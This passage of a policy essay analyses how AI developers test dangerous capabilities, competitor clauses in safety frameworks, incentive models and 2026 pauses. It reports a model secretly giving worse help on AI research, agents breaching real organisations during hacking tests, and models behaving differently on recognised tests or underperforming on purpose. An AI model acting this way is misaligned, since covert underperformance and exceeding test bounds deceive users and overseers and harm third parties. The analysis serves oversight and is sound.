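Others took the results as a serious warning. Fortune reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, thought Mythos's hacking abilities called for urgent international cooperation. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that policymakers should worry less about misuse of the model and more about losing control of such systems.

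Altman's opinion on the charge of hype counts for little by itself, because he runs a direct competitor. Marcus makes a better argument, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. But by his own account they did it "in a simplified preparation", which is an easier test. If these models did as well under the conditions Anthropic used, that would be strong evidence that the company had exaggerated. Success on the easier test shows only that the gap between them and Mythos was smaller than some people thought.

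Some of Anthropic's claims were also easier for outsiders to check than others. The OpenBSD flaw was real, and OpenBSD's developers have fixed it. The claim of "thousands" had much less support at the time because Anthropic hadn't reported how many of the findings anyone had validated, so readers had good reason to wait for evidence.

Two months later the company released a version with added safeguards. The release is weak evidence on whether the original alarm was false or sincere. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treats it as a sign that the alarm was false, but a sincere company would probably also have done the same once it had built safeguards and given defenders a head start.

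*Behold Mythos!* also describes developers' anger after the release, when they learned that the model deliberately gave worse help with some AI research without telling the user. Anthropic soon changed this so that the model would either refuse openly or pass the request to a weaker model and tell the user. This harm to the company's reputation came from hiding a safeguard, not from publishing a test result.

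The accusations are well documented, but there is little evidence of how much they hurt Anthropic. A few sharp comments from critics and a rival are not evidence that any customer left.

### When a test goes wrong

Strict testing can also damage a company's reputation if the tests cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. METR investigated the break-in and published its findings in August. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.

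A light test could hardly have gone wrong in this way, because a model that only answers written questions can't reach anyone's network. The choices that make a hacking test realistic also create this danger. A developer that avoids such tests avoids the bad publicity too, but its customers may later discover the same abilities in less controlled conditions.

Some of this bad publicity is fair, because the organisations affected had not agreed to take part and keeping a model inside its test is the tester's job. But a reader who learns only that a company's model attacked someone can't tell how much of the incident was due to poor containment and how much to a strict test of a capable model. Rivals may have equally capable models and no incident to report because they never ran the test.

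Besides embarrassment, the consequences included an investigation by Senator Josh Hawley, which Axios reported in September in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations for a time, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was sensible while Anthropic improved its precautions, but it also meant less evidence about what its models could do.

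### Evidence that strict testing pays

In response to these drawbacks, people often claim that a reputation for honest testing wins business customers, attracts staff and earns regulators' trust. These claims are plausible. A bank may prefer a supplier that finds problems before its customers do, and researchers who worry about AI may want to work for a company that takes its dangers seriously.

There is some evidence that a frightening result needn't drive anyone away. After Anthropic called Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public, businesses joined the group with access to it. Marcus writes that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement and that the company held meetings in Washington, and Neowin reports that governments around the world raised alarms. But investors may simply have been impressed by a powerful model, whatever they thought of the testing, and governments may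 pay attention to a company without trusting it.

If announcing a danger raises a company's value, the company has less reason to fear for its reputation, but outsiders have more reason to suspect its motives. A developer could respond to that suspicion by giving up something it plainly wants. Holding back a model and losing the sales might reassure them, though less so if the announcement itself attracts investors.

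Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of strict testing on a company's sales, hiring or treatment by regulators. Such a study would be difficult because developers usually announce test results together with a new model, so a researcher would have to separate customers' reaction to the testing from their reaction to the product. For now, there is little evidence that strict testing ruins a company's reputation or that it pays for itself.

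Public scorecards could give careful companies some of the credit they miss. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers set their limits for acceptable risk, mostly in frameworks from 2025. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The economists' argument depends on people being able to see easily which companies have published nothing, and a comparison like this shows them.

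But scorecards can give companies credit for tests that don't measure what a model knows. The Institute notes that xAI was the only company with numerical limits for biology and chemistry, which required its model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. A model with very dangerous knowledge could pass this rigorous-looking test by refusing to answer.

Scorecards in other fields have had the same problem. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that report cards led some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improved their scores without improving their care. A scorecard that counted dangerous findings against AI developers would similarly encourage them to run weak tests. Scoring testing effort, as SaferAI partly does, avoids this, but a company can earn those points with a well-written framework. There is also no good evidence yet that customers choose a model based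 on its developer's score.

### Reporting results so that readers can compare them

A careful developer can reduce the comparison problem by publishing its model's results from both before and after safeguards, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. If a company publishes only the results from before safeguards, its product may seem very dangerous, and if it publishes only those from after, the underlying model may seem harmless.

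Bowen and colleagues illustrate this with four models that are now long out of date. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75% on chemistry questions chosen as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Given 39 dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and the other three models 10–15% of the time.

If the limit for dangerous knowledge were 60%, o1 and GPT-4o would look equally bad before accounting for safeguards, but only GPT-4o would look bad afterwards. OpenAI might reasonably offer o1 through its own servers while guarding the weights closely, but GPT-4o would need better safeguards first. If the limit were 80%, all four models would pass, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would matter mainly as a warning about later models. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so the knowledge scores are lower bounds.

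One objection is that a developer needs only one good reason to call a model safe, so it doesn't need to measure refusals in a model that can't do anything dangerous. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will need working refusals when a later model can do dangerous things. Another objection is that a helpful-only version is worth stealing, and they accept that the developer has to protect it carefully. A company that tests strictly has already made such a version, so this adds no extra burden.

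The developer should also report how hard it tried and the score at each level of effort. For the forty hacking exercises, it could publish the table below. The second column shows what a reader would know about a rival that ran only the light test on an equally capable model.

| Conditions | Strict developer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Released version, one attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Helpful-only version, one attempt | 11 | Not reported |
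| With tools | 19 | Not reported |
| With tools and ten attempts | 27 | Not reported |

Readers who see only the headline scores will compare 27 with 6, but the full table lets them compare 6 with 6 and shows that the rival left out three tests. This partly restores the condition Milgrom's argument needs, because readers can tell that results are missing, even if they can't tell whether the rival hid them or never ran the tests.

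The strict developer can do some of this without its rivals' help by running the light test on their released models, as long as it gives its own model the same tools, attempts and token budget. Readers would be right to be somewhat suspicious of a company's tests of its competitors, so the developer should publish enough of the method for others to repeat the tests.

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, since a detailed account of where a model succeeds could guide an attacker. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies at least say publicly which thresholds a model crossed and give the details to a government institute, which would publish a summary. The developer can usually be more open about its effort than about its results. An attacker learns little from the number of attempts, the token budget or whether the testers removed the model's refusals, but a reader needs these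 facts to tell a strict test from a light one.

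## Deciding whether to keep the standard when rivals test less

A developer can test strictly, act on doubtful results and publish them while its rivals do none of these things. Whether it should continue alone depends on how much it values the added safety, what the testing costs, and how much business it loses to a less careful rival. A small model with invented numbers shows how these factors combine.

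### A model with two developers

Two developers each choose between strict and light testing. Each one that tests strictly gives both a safety benefit of 3, because a disaster involving either would hurt them both. It also loses 2 to compute, staff and delay. If only one developer tests strictly, it loses a further 2 in business, which its rival gains.

| | B tests strictly | B tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
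| A tests strictly | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| A tests lightly | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both companies test strictly, each gets a benefit of 3 from its own testing and 3 from its rival's, minus 2 for doing the testing, which leaves 4. If only one tests strictly, it gets a single benefit of 3, minus 2 for the testing and 2 for lost business, which leaves −1. Its rival gets the same benefit of 3 without testing strictly, plus the extra business.

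A does better by testing lightly whether it expects B to be strict (5 against 4) or to test lightly (0 against −1). The same is true for B, so both test lightly and get 0, when they could both have had 4 by being strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in it without being reckless or stupid.

Write *v* for the value a developer puts on the benefit from its own strict tests, *c* for their cost and *L* for the business at stake. By switching from light to strict, the developer gains *v*, pays *c* and gives up *L*, whatever its rival does. So it should test strictly even on its own if

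*v* > *c* + *L*

In the example, the benefit of 3 is less than 2 + 2, so strict testing falls short by 1. A company would keep testing strictly when its rivals did not if it valued the benefit at 5, or if it stood to lose only 0.5 in business.

The outcome also changes if customers or recruits avoid a company for being the only one to test lightly. Suppose this lowers the company's payoff by 2, from 5 to 3. It would get 4 by matching its strict rival, so once both companies test strictly, neither has a reason to stop.

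But the penalty doesn't make them both switch to strict testing. If both test lightly, neither stands out, and the first to become strict still drops from 0 to −1. Each one's better choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be strict with probability *p*, A's average payoff is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) from strict testing and 3*p* from light testing. Strict testing is better only if *p* is above one half.

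In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, describes a penalty of this kind in hiring. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates will name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Neither offers figures. The penalty is also harder to apply to testing than to most practices, because outsiders mostly can't see how strictly a company tests.

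Now suppose B values each safety benefit at only 0.5, perhaps because it thinks people exaggerate the danger. If both companies are strict, B gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when neither is, so A can't win it over by setting an example or promising to match it. B would join in only if the market penalty were more than 3.5. A developer facing this rival can choose between −1 and 0.

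### What earlier models add

In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which being careful slows a team down. Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

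If two teams know that the leader is ahead by an amount *d*, and the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own level to just below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *d* to that team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The other team holds back only if *s* is no greater than *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the enmity were only 0.2, the leader could stay ahead while being completely safe.

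A developer can be more careful than its rivals if it has a long lead or doesn't much mind losing to them. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for a developer that publishes its models' scores, because rivals can use them to judge how close the race is. It could still publish how hard it tested, which reveals less about its position.

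*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Most of them correspond to a number in the two-developer model. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other (a high *p*), gain a lot from cooperating (the 4), lose little by cooperating alone (the −1), gain little by exploiting a careful rival (the 5), and suffer badly if nobody cooperates (the 0). A developer can try to change these numbers, for instance by finding a cheaper way to test.

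The two-developer model probably overstates the lone strict tester's total, because it includes the full benefit of 3. If an attacker can switch to the rival's equally capable AI model, the strict tester's benefit may be only 1, and its total falls to −3. AI companies use much the same reasoning to justify lowering their safeguards when a competitor does less.

### Competitor clauses since 2023

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that lets a developer lower its requirements if a competitor does less. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and promote these frameworks in 2023, recalls that METR's first post about the frameworks already suggested such a clause. A company using it would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe, and would still have had to test rigorously for dangerous capabilities.

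*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI policy brief, traces how the clauses spread. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened the exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government.

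OpenAI had no such clause in its 2023 framework but added one in April 2025. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity.

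Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had no competitor clause either. In February 2025 the company said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower the security around a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security.

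| Framework | What a competitor's behaviour can change | Does it relax testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Restrictions, in an extreme emergency | Not explicitly |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | Required safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Required safeguards | No, and it requires proof about the competitor |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the "protocols" | Possibly, since the word is broad |
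| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Mainly security levels | No |
| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model counts as over the threshold | Not directly |

Apart from Google DeepMind's deleted line, these clauses are about safeguards. None explicitly lets a developer test less because its competitors do. OpenAI's clause creates extra work, because the company has to establish what another developer's model can do.

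Meta's rule differs because it affects the verdict. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if the feared attack would not happen without "this particular model". If a competitor has already released something equally dangerous, Meta's model may fall below the threshold no matter how capable it is. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with tools that are already available. When a model "did not reach the threshold" under such a rule, readers can't tell whether it lacks the dangerous ability or isn't the first to have it.

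A clause that relaxes only safeguards can still weaken testing, because a developer that has decided to match a careless rival's safeguards has much less reason to find out what its own model can do.

Testing can also weaken for reasons unrelated to a clause. In late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks from its models, and divided the biological and cyber work among other teams. The Russian technology site iXBT reports that the company kept the framework, citing the Financial Times, in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The same people may be running the same tests on other teams, but no single team now has the responsibilities that Preparedness had.

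### What a developer must establish before it relies on a clause

Williams and colleagues break the decision into three steps. The developer must show that a competitor's model has passed a capability threshold, that the competitor lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They point out that the frameworks don't explain how to do any of this.

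The first step is difficult because developers often can't settle the question even for their own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. For a competitor's model, they may have only a press release, in which the competitor may have exaggerated. At the second step, a developer may think safeguards are missing when they are only hidden. A developer with an independent 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps would be right at all three only 51% of the time.

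Strict developers treat doubt about their own models as danger. They could easily make the further mistake of applying the same rule to a competitor's model, using "we can't rule out that it is over the threshold" as a reason to lower their own safeguards. For a competitor's model, caution requires the opposite rule, that the clause applies only if the developer can show that the model is dangerous. OpenAI rightly demands rigorous confirmation.

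The third step depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say that the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. For example, a terrorist might already use a famous model and never have heard of the competitor's more dangerous one. If the famous model's developer weakened its safeguards, the terrorist would get help he couldn't get before.

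The argument is even weaker for models that act on their own, because the existence of one risky model does not make another safe. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

Standards could fall a little at a time even if every assessment were perfect. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company adds a small risk, judges it acceptable, and leaves a slightly worse baseline for the next. Ten decisions that each raise the total risk by 5% raise it by 63% overall. A regulator or another body tracking the total could intervene, but a company that looks only at its own contribution has no reason to notice the buildup. Williams and colleagues also describe a faster decline, in which one company drops its safeguards and the others quickly follow.

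Testing could erode in the same way. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 attempts at a dangerous task, then cuts the number by a fifth with each new model because its rivals make far fewer. No single cut would look like abandoning the standard, but after five the developer is down to about 980 attempts. If they all fail, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 0.3%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 failed attempts.

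The argument from marginal risk is a poor reason to test less, because a developer can't tell how much risk its model adds to what is already available unless it knows what the model can do. The exception is a model plainly weaker than one anyone can download, provided that someone has tested the downloadable model properly.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. It had described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Williams and Freund report that the new version removed that language and the implied promise to pause. The new version also changed protection against theft by state-level attackers from a requirement for more capable models to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to produce an affirmative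 case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also added a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports cover its public models and some that it uses only internally.

The company has revised the policy four times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. They apply in three situations:

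- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that the risk is contained, Anthropic will delay as needed until it at least matches their overall protection.
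- If a competitor has a much better way of reducing a risk, at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

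The older competitor clause started from strong safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if others did less. Williams and Freund observe that the new policy starts from a lower level and promises more if others do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The burden of proof has also shifted, because doubt about Anthropic's own model used to require more caution, while under the appendix Anthropic now has no extra obligation when it is unclear whether a competitor is close behind or is being careful.

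Anthropic has also changed its rules for testing several times:

| Version | How hard to test | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Specific rules, such as 1% of compute for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer | Every three months |
| 2.0 (2024) | Match the efforts expected of attackers and estimate later improvements informally | After a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements |
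| 3.4 (2026) | Put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk | Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when a new public model is significantly more capable |

The 2024 change had little to do with competitors. Anthropic explains that specific methods went out of date and that testing every three months left teams too little time to improve the tests. Those are decent reasons. Matching attackers' efforts is also arguably a better standard than a fixed 1%, which could be too much or too little.

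Version 3.4, the latest, is much looser. It doesn't require testers to match attackers' efforts, or require Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold if the company can't show otherwise. Anthropic may well still do both. But an employee who thinks a test is too weak can no longer point to a specific rule it breaks, only to the words "significant effort".

In return, the company must disclose more. It must publish its evaluation results for every model that a Risk Report covers, subject to redactions, and admit when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the argument that its contribution to the risk is small, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. It must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

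The revisions since February have been mixed. In April Anthropic clarified that it might pause even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. In July it decided that AI tools could greatly speed up research work without crossing its threshold for automated research, as long as overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic argues that progress would then have no clear tendency to accelerate. That may be right, but the July decision shows that a company can keep the same test and still change what its results mean.

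### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its evidence had been too unclear to persuade others to act. Governments had moved away from safety rules and towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the protections Anthropic expected to need at higher capability levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

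These reasons stem from the collective action problem in the two-developer model. Anthropic argues that if one company paused and the others did not, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, while the careful ones would no longer be able to carry out safety research. It says this situation has "not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky defends the change partly by arguing that a firm promise can force a company into a mistake. He says a pause might make sense in some circumstances, but nobody can reliably specify them in advance because they depend on the political climate and on what evidence others would find convincing. He thinks that if one company paused alone today, its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thinks the leading company is the most credible one to propose that everyone slow down, so falling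 behind could make a general slowdown less likely.

Karnofsky strongly doubts that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where every company would prefer that all of them were careful but they have trouble trusting each other. He believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. They resemble the developer that values safety at 0.5, which would turn down mutual strictness even if it were guaranteed. If he is right, a careful company loses little by admitting that it won't pause alone, because such rivals wouldn't have followed its example anyway.

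He doesn't name these companies, so outsiders can't check the claim. The claim is also about pausing, which costs far more than testing. In the model, a developer would rather both sides test strictly than both test lightly if 2*v* is greater than the cost, *c*. A rival with *v* = 0.5 would accept a cost of 0.8 but not 2. So a company that would never join a pause might still agree to run better tests if they were cheap enough.

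Karnofsky describes the new appendix as a signal of intentions with small benefits and small drawbacks, and doesn't claim that it solves the problem. A stronger version might require Anthropic to pause unless it had positive evidence that its competitors were careful. He rejects this because the company can rarely know what its competitors are doing, and might end up committed to a pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

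### Broken promises and lost precedent

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Other critics say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding, and that some people had chosen jobs partly because of it.

Karnofsky replies that he never saw the policies as a way to bring about a voluntary pause and always expected large revisions. He says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, but he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

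The critics have the stronger argument. The phrase "public commitment not to train or deploy" is clear, and the clause that qualified it was in a footnote. Williams and Freund, who ended up fairly sympathetic to the new policy, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. This also hurts a company that wants credit for strict testing, because its claims about how hard it tried are now less credible.

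Williams and Freund consider two alternatives Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, but then it would have had a strong incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer Anthropic's decision to change the promise openly. Many of the critics would presumably have preferred the pause.

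Critics also object to the loss of a precedent. While one leading company said it would go ahead only if it could show that the risk was low, others had to explain why they would not do the same. If no company makes that commitment, going ahead without showing that the risk is low becomes normal practice. Williams and Freund share some of this concern because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now copy its weaker commitments but not its extra disclosure.

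One of Karnofsky's arguments supports the critics here. He says that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. A practice that the last company abandons is therefore harder to turn into law. This applies to strict testing because some companies have done it. A developer that continues it shows regulators that it is feasible and roughly what it costs, even if no rival follows. For pauses, Karnofsky can answer that no company was really going to pause, so there was no practice to lose.

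Karnofsky's view that public goals can motivate staff without the threat of a pause has some early support. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, and met it on 6 October, almost three months early. This is only one goal, about safeguards, and Anthropic judged the result itself, but a company that ignored non-binding goals would not have met it.

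Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since pushed harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development. In November, Amodei outlined principles for legislation.

### What the delays of 2026 cost

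The second half of 2026 provides some evidence on whether a leading company can slow down without falling too far behind its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work they could have continued.

OpenAI tightened its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Eleven days later it said it had also stopped some of its training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Amelia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, for "as long as it takes". *OpenAI is rewriting its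 safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power.

OpenAI paused training again in the autumn and held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company acknowledged that its safety requirements slow its releases.

Anthropic announced its own delays on 30 November. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. It paused general release of new frontier models, postponed full internal use of one, and promised not to use such models for research on their successors for the first 14 days after training. Amodei said that no incident had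 prompted the training delay.

Anthropic's six-week delay is as long as the hypothetical testing delay that would set a developer back 1.6 to 1.7 points on Epoch AI's index. It may set Anthropic back further, because it postpones the start of a new model as well as the release of existing ones. The company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work.

Amodei calls the delays costly, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a figure for the sales it lost. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day and around $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. The fall came before Amodei's essay and during a wider sell-off in AI shares, so it should not be blamed on the delays. Investors had hardly had time to react,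 so the remaining $1.3 trillion is not evidence that they approved. The published accounts of OpenAI's pauses describe the time and computing power they required, but not their effect on revenue or customers.

The companies' decisions are better evidence than the share price. Anthropic's managers know far more about its finances than outsiders do, and they chose a voluntary delay less than two weeks after the company went public. They must have expected the company to survive it. They may also have expected the delay to help its reputation, or hoped to encourage regulation that would slow its competitors too. Amodei claims that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead many times for its mission, but thezvi replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

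So the claim that any delay would put a leading developer too far behind looks wrong. No one has yet tested whether stopping for a year or more would do so, as Anthropic feared under its old policy. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both slowing down in the autumn, so the pauses weren't a clear case of one company acting alone, and each lost less ground to the other than it would have if the other hadn't slowed down.

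They were also mostly about security, monitoring and safeguards, which tend to cost more than tests. The programme of hacking exercises described earlier would cost about $600,000, or around 1% of the cost of a large training run. A company that can accept a 20% increase in its computing use can't plausibly call this too expensive. It could still object to the delay if a test takes months, or to the safeguards it would need if the test found a dangerous capability.

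This is less reassuring for smaller developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling strong models, which their customers could keep using during the delay. A company with one competitive model and enough money for a few months might not survive a six-week delay in releasing it, even if its tests cost very little.

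## Agreeing a common testing standard among developers

A strict developer loses business and reputation largely because its rivals test less strictly. If all developers agreed on how strictly to test, some of those losses would disappear. But a vague agreement could make things worse, because a company that tested lightly could claim to meet the same standard as one that tested strictly.

### What a standard has to fix

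In the invented set of forty hacking exercises, the same model solved between six and twenty-seven, depending on the version, the tools and the number of attempts. Developers that agree on the exercises but not on all three of these conditions can still report very different scores for equally capable models. Even with identical scores, they can reach opposite conclusions unless they have agreed how to decide when the results are uncertain.

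| What to fix | Wording that binds nobody | Wording an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | "The model" | A helpful-only version of the final model, and of any stronger model that staff already use |
| Elicitation effort | "State-of-the-art methods" | At least twenty set-ups, continuing until three different methods in a row each add less than one exercise |
| Attempts and budget | "Repeated attempts" | 75 attempts at each exercise, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt |
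| Doubt | Safeguards if tests show danger | Safeguards unless the model solves fewer than twelve exercises |
| Reporting | "Key results" | The score at each level of effort, who ran the tests, and every departure from the plan |

The numbers are only examples, but a standard needs numbers of this kind, and testing to them needn't be ruinously expensive. The 3,000 attempts would cost $60,000 at $20 each, not including the cost of finding the best set-up.

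The clause about models that staff already use matters because a company may rely on a model internally long before selling it. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), GovAI researcher Alan Chan said that companies' published evaluations "maybe have not been representative" of where they had used their models.

Outside testers also need access to the right version of a model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early report on GPT-4 testing by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of. ARC wrote that, to make a reliable judgment, it would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers both early snapshots of o3 and the final candidates for release. But METR had relatively little time with o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little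 time*, and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores. A standard that covered only access would not have addressed this lack of time.

Developers should also have to show that their tests work. Under UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, anyone submitting a test must provide evidence that a person or a leading model can complete at least one sample. They must also check the records of a run for tool failures that could make a model underperform. Requiring one solved sample is a weak check, since the other samples could still be broken, but it would rule out a test that no model could pass.

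### A list of tests or a duty to match an attacker

The simplest standard is a fixed list of tests that every developer runs the same way. Readers can compare the scores, and an auditor can easily check that a developer ran everything on the list.

A company can satisfy such a list without learning much about its model. If the list allows 10 million tokens per attempt, every developer will miss the abilities that AISI found only with larger budgets. A company could also train its model to do badly on the listed exercises while leaving closely related abilities intact. Even if the company is honest, its model may recognise familiar questions and behave differently.

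Business Standard reports that Anthropic warned in November 2026 about test questions that are predictable or appear in a model's training data. A model that has seen the answers looks safer than it is in a test of good behaviour, and more dangerous than it is in a capability test. The second error can still do harm, because it gives the developer a ready excuse to dismiss a high score.

An evaluator can guard against some of this by keeping a second set of exercises secret. If a model solves five of the forty public exercises but fourteen of forty equally hard secret ones, the public score is not a reliable measure of its ability. The evaluator has to replace the secret exercises regularly, since each use exposes them to the company.

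A standard could instead require developers to match a specified attacker, such as a skilled group with $100,000 of computing power. This requirement goes out of date more slowly, because developers have to adopt new methods when attackers do. But a company can comply by spending the $100,000 on 10,000 attempts with one poor set-up. It can also argue that the specified attacker should be weaker or, like G42, list sensible methods without showing that they are enough.

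A workable standard probably needs both, plus a way to catch a developer that didn't try hard enough. It could give an outside team the same access for four weeks to try to beat the developer's score. If the developer reported that the model solved fifteen of forty tasks and the outsiders got it to solve twenty-two, the developer's testing would fail the standard, regardless of the verdict on the model. This measures under-elicitation directly, which no checklist does. The measured gap is still only a lower bound on under-elicitation, because the outsiders may also miss something.

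Official standards are moving towards general principles. NIST, the US government's standards agency, outlined an AI testing standard that it did not expect to prescribe specific methods, for the good reason that methods change too quickly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. An appendix could include the detail that matters here, if somebody kept it up to date.

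### What the Frontier Model Forum has agreed

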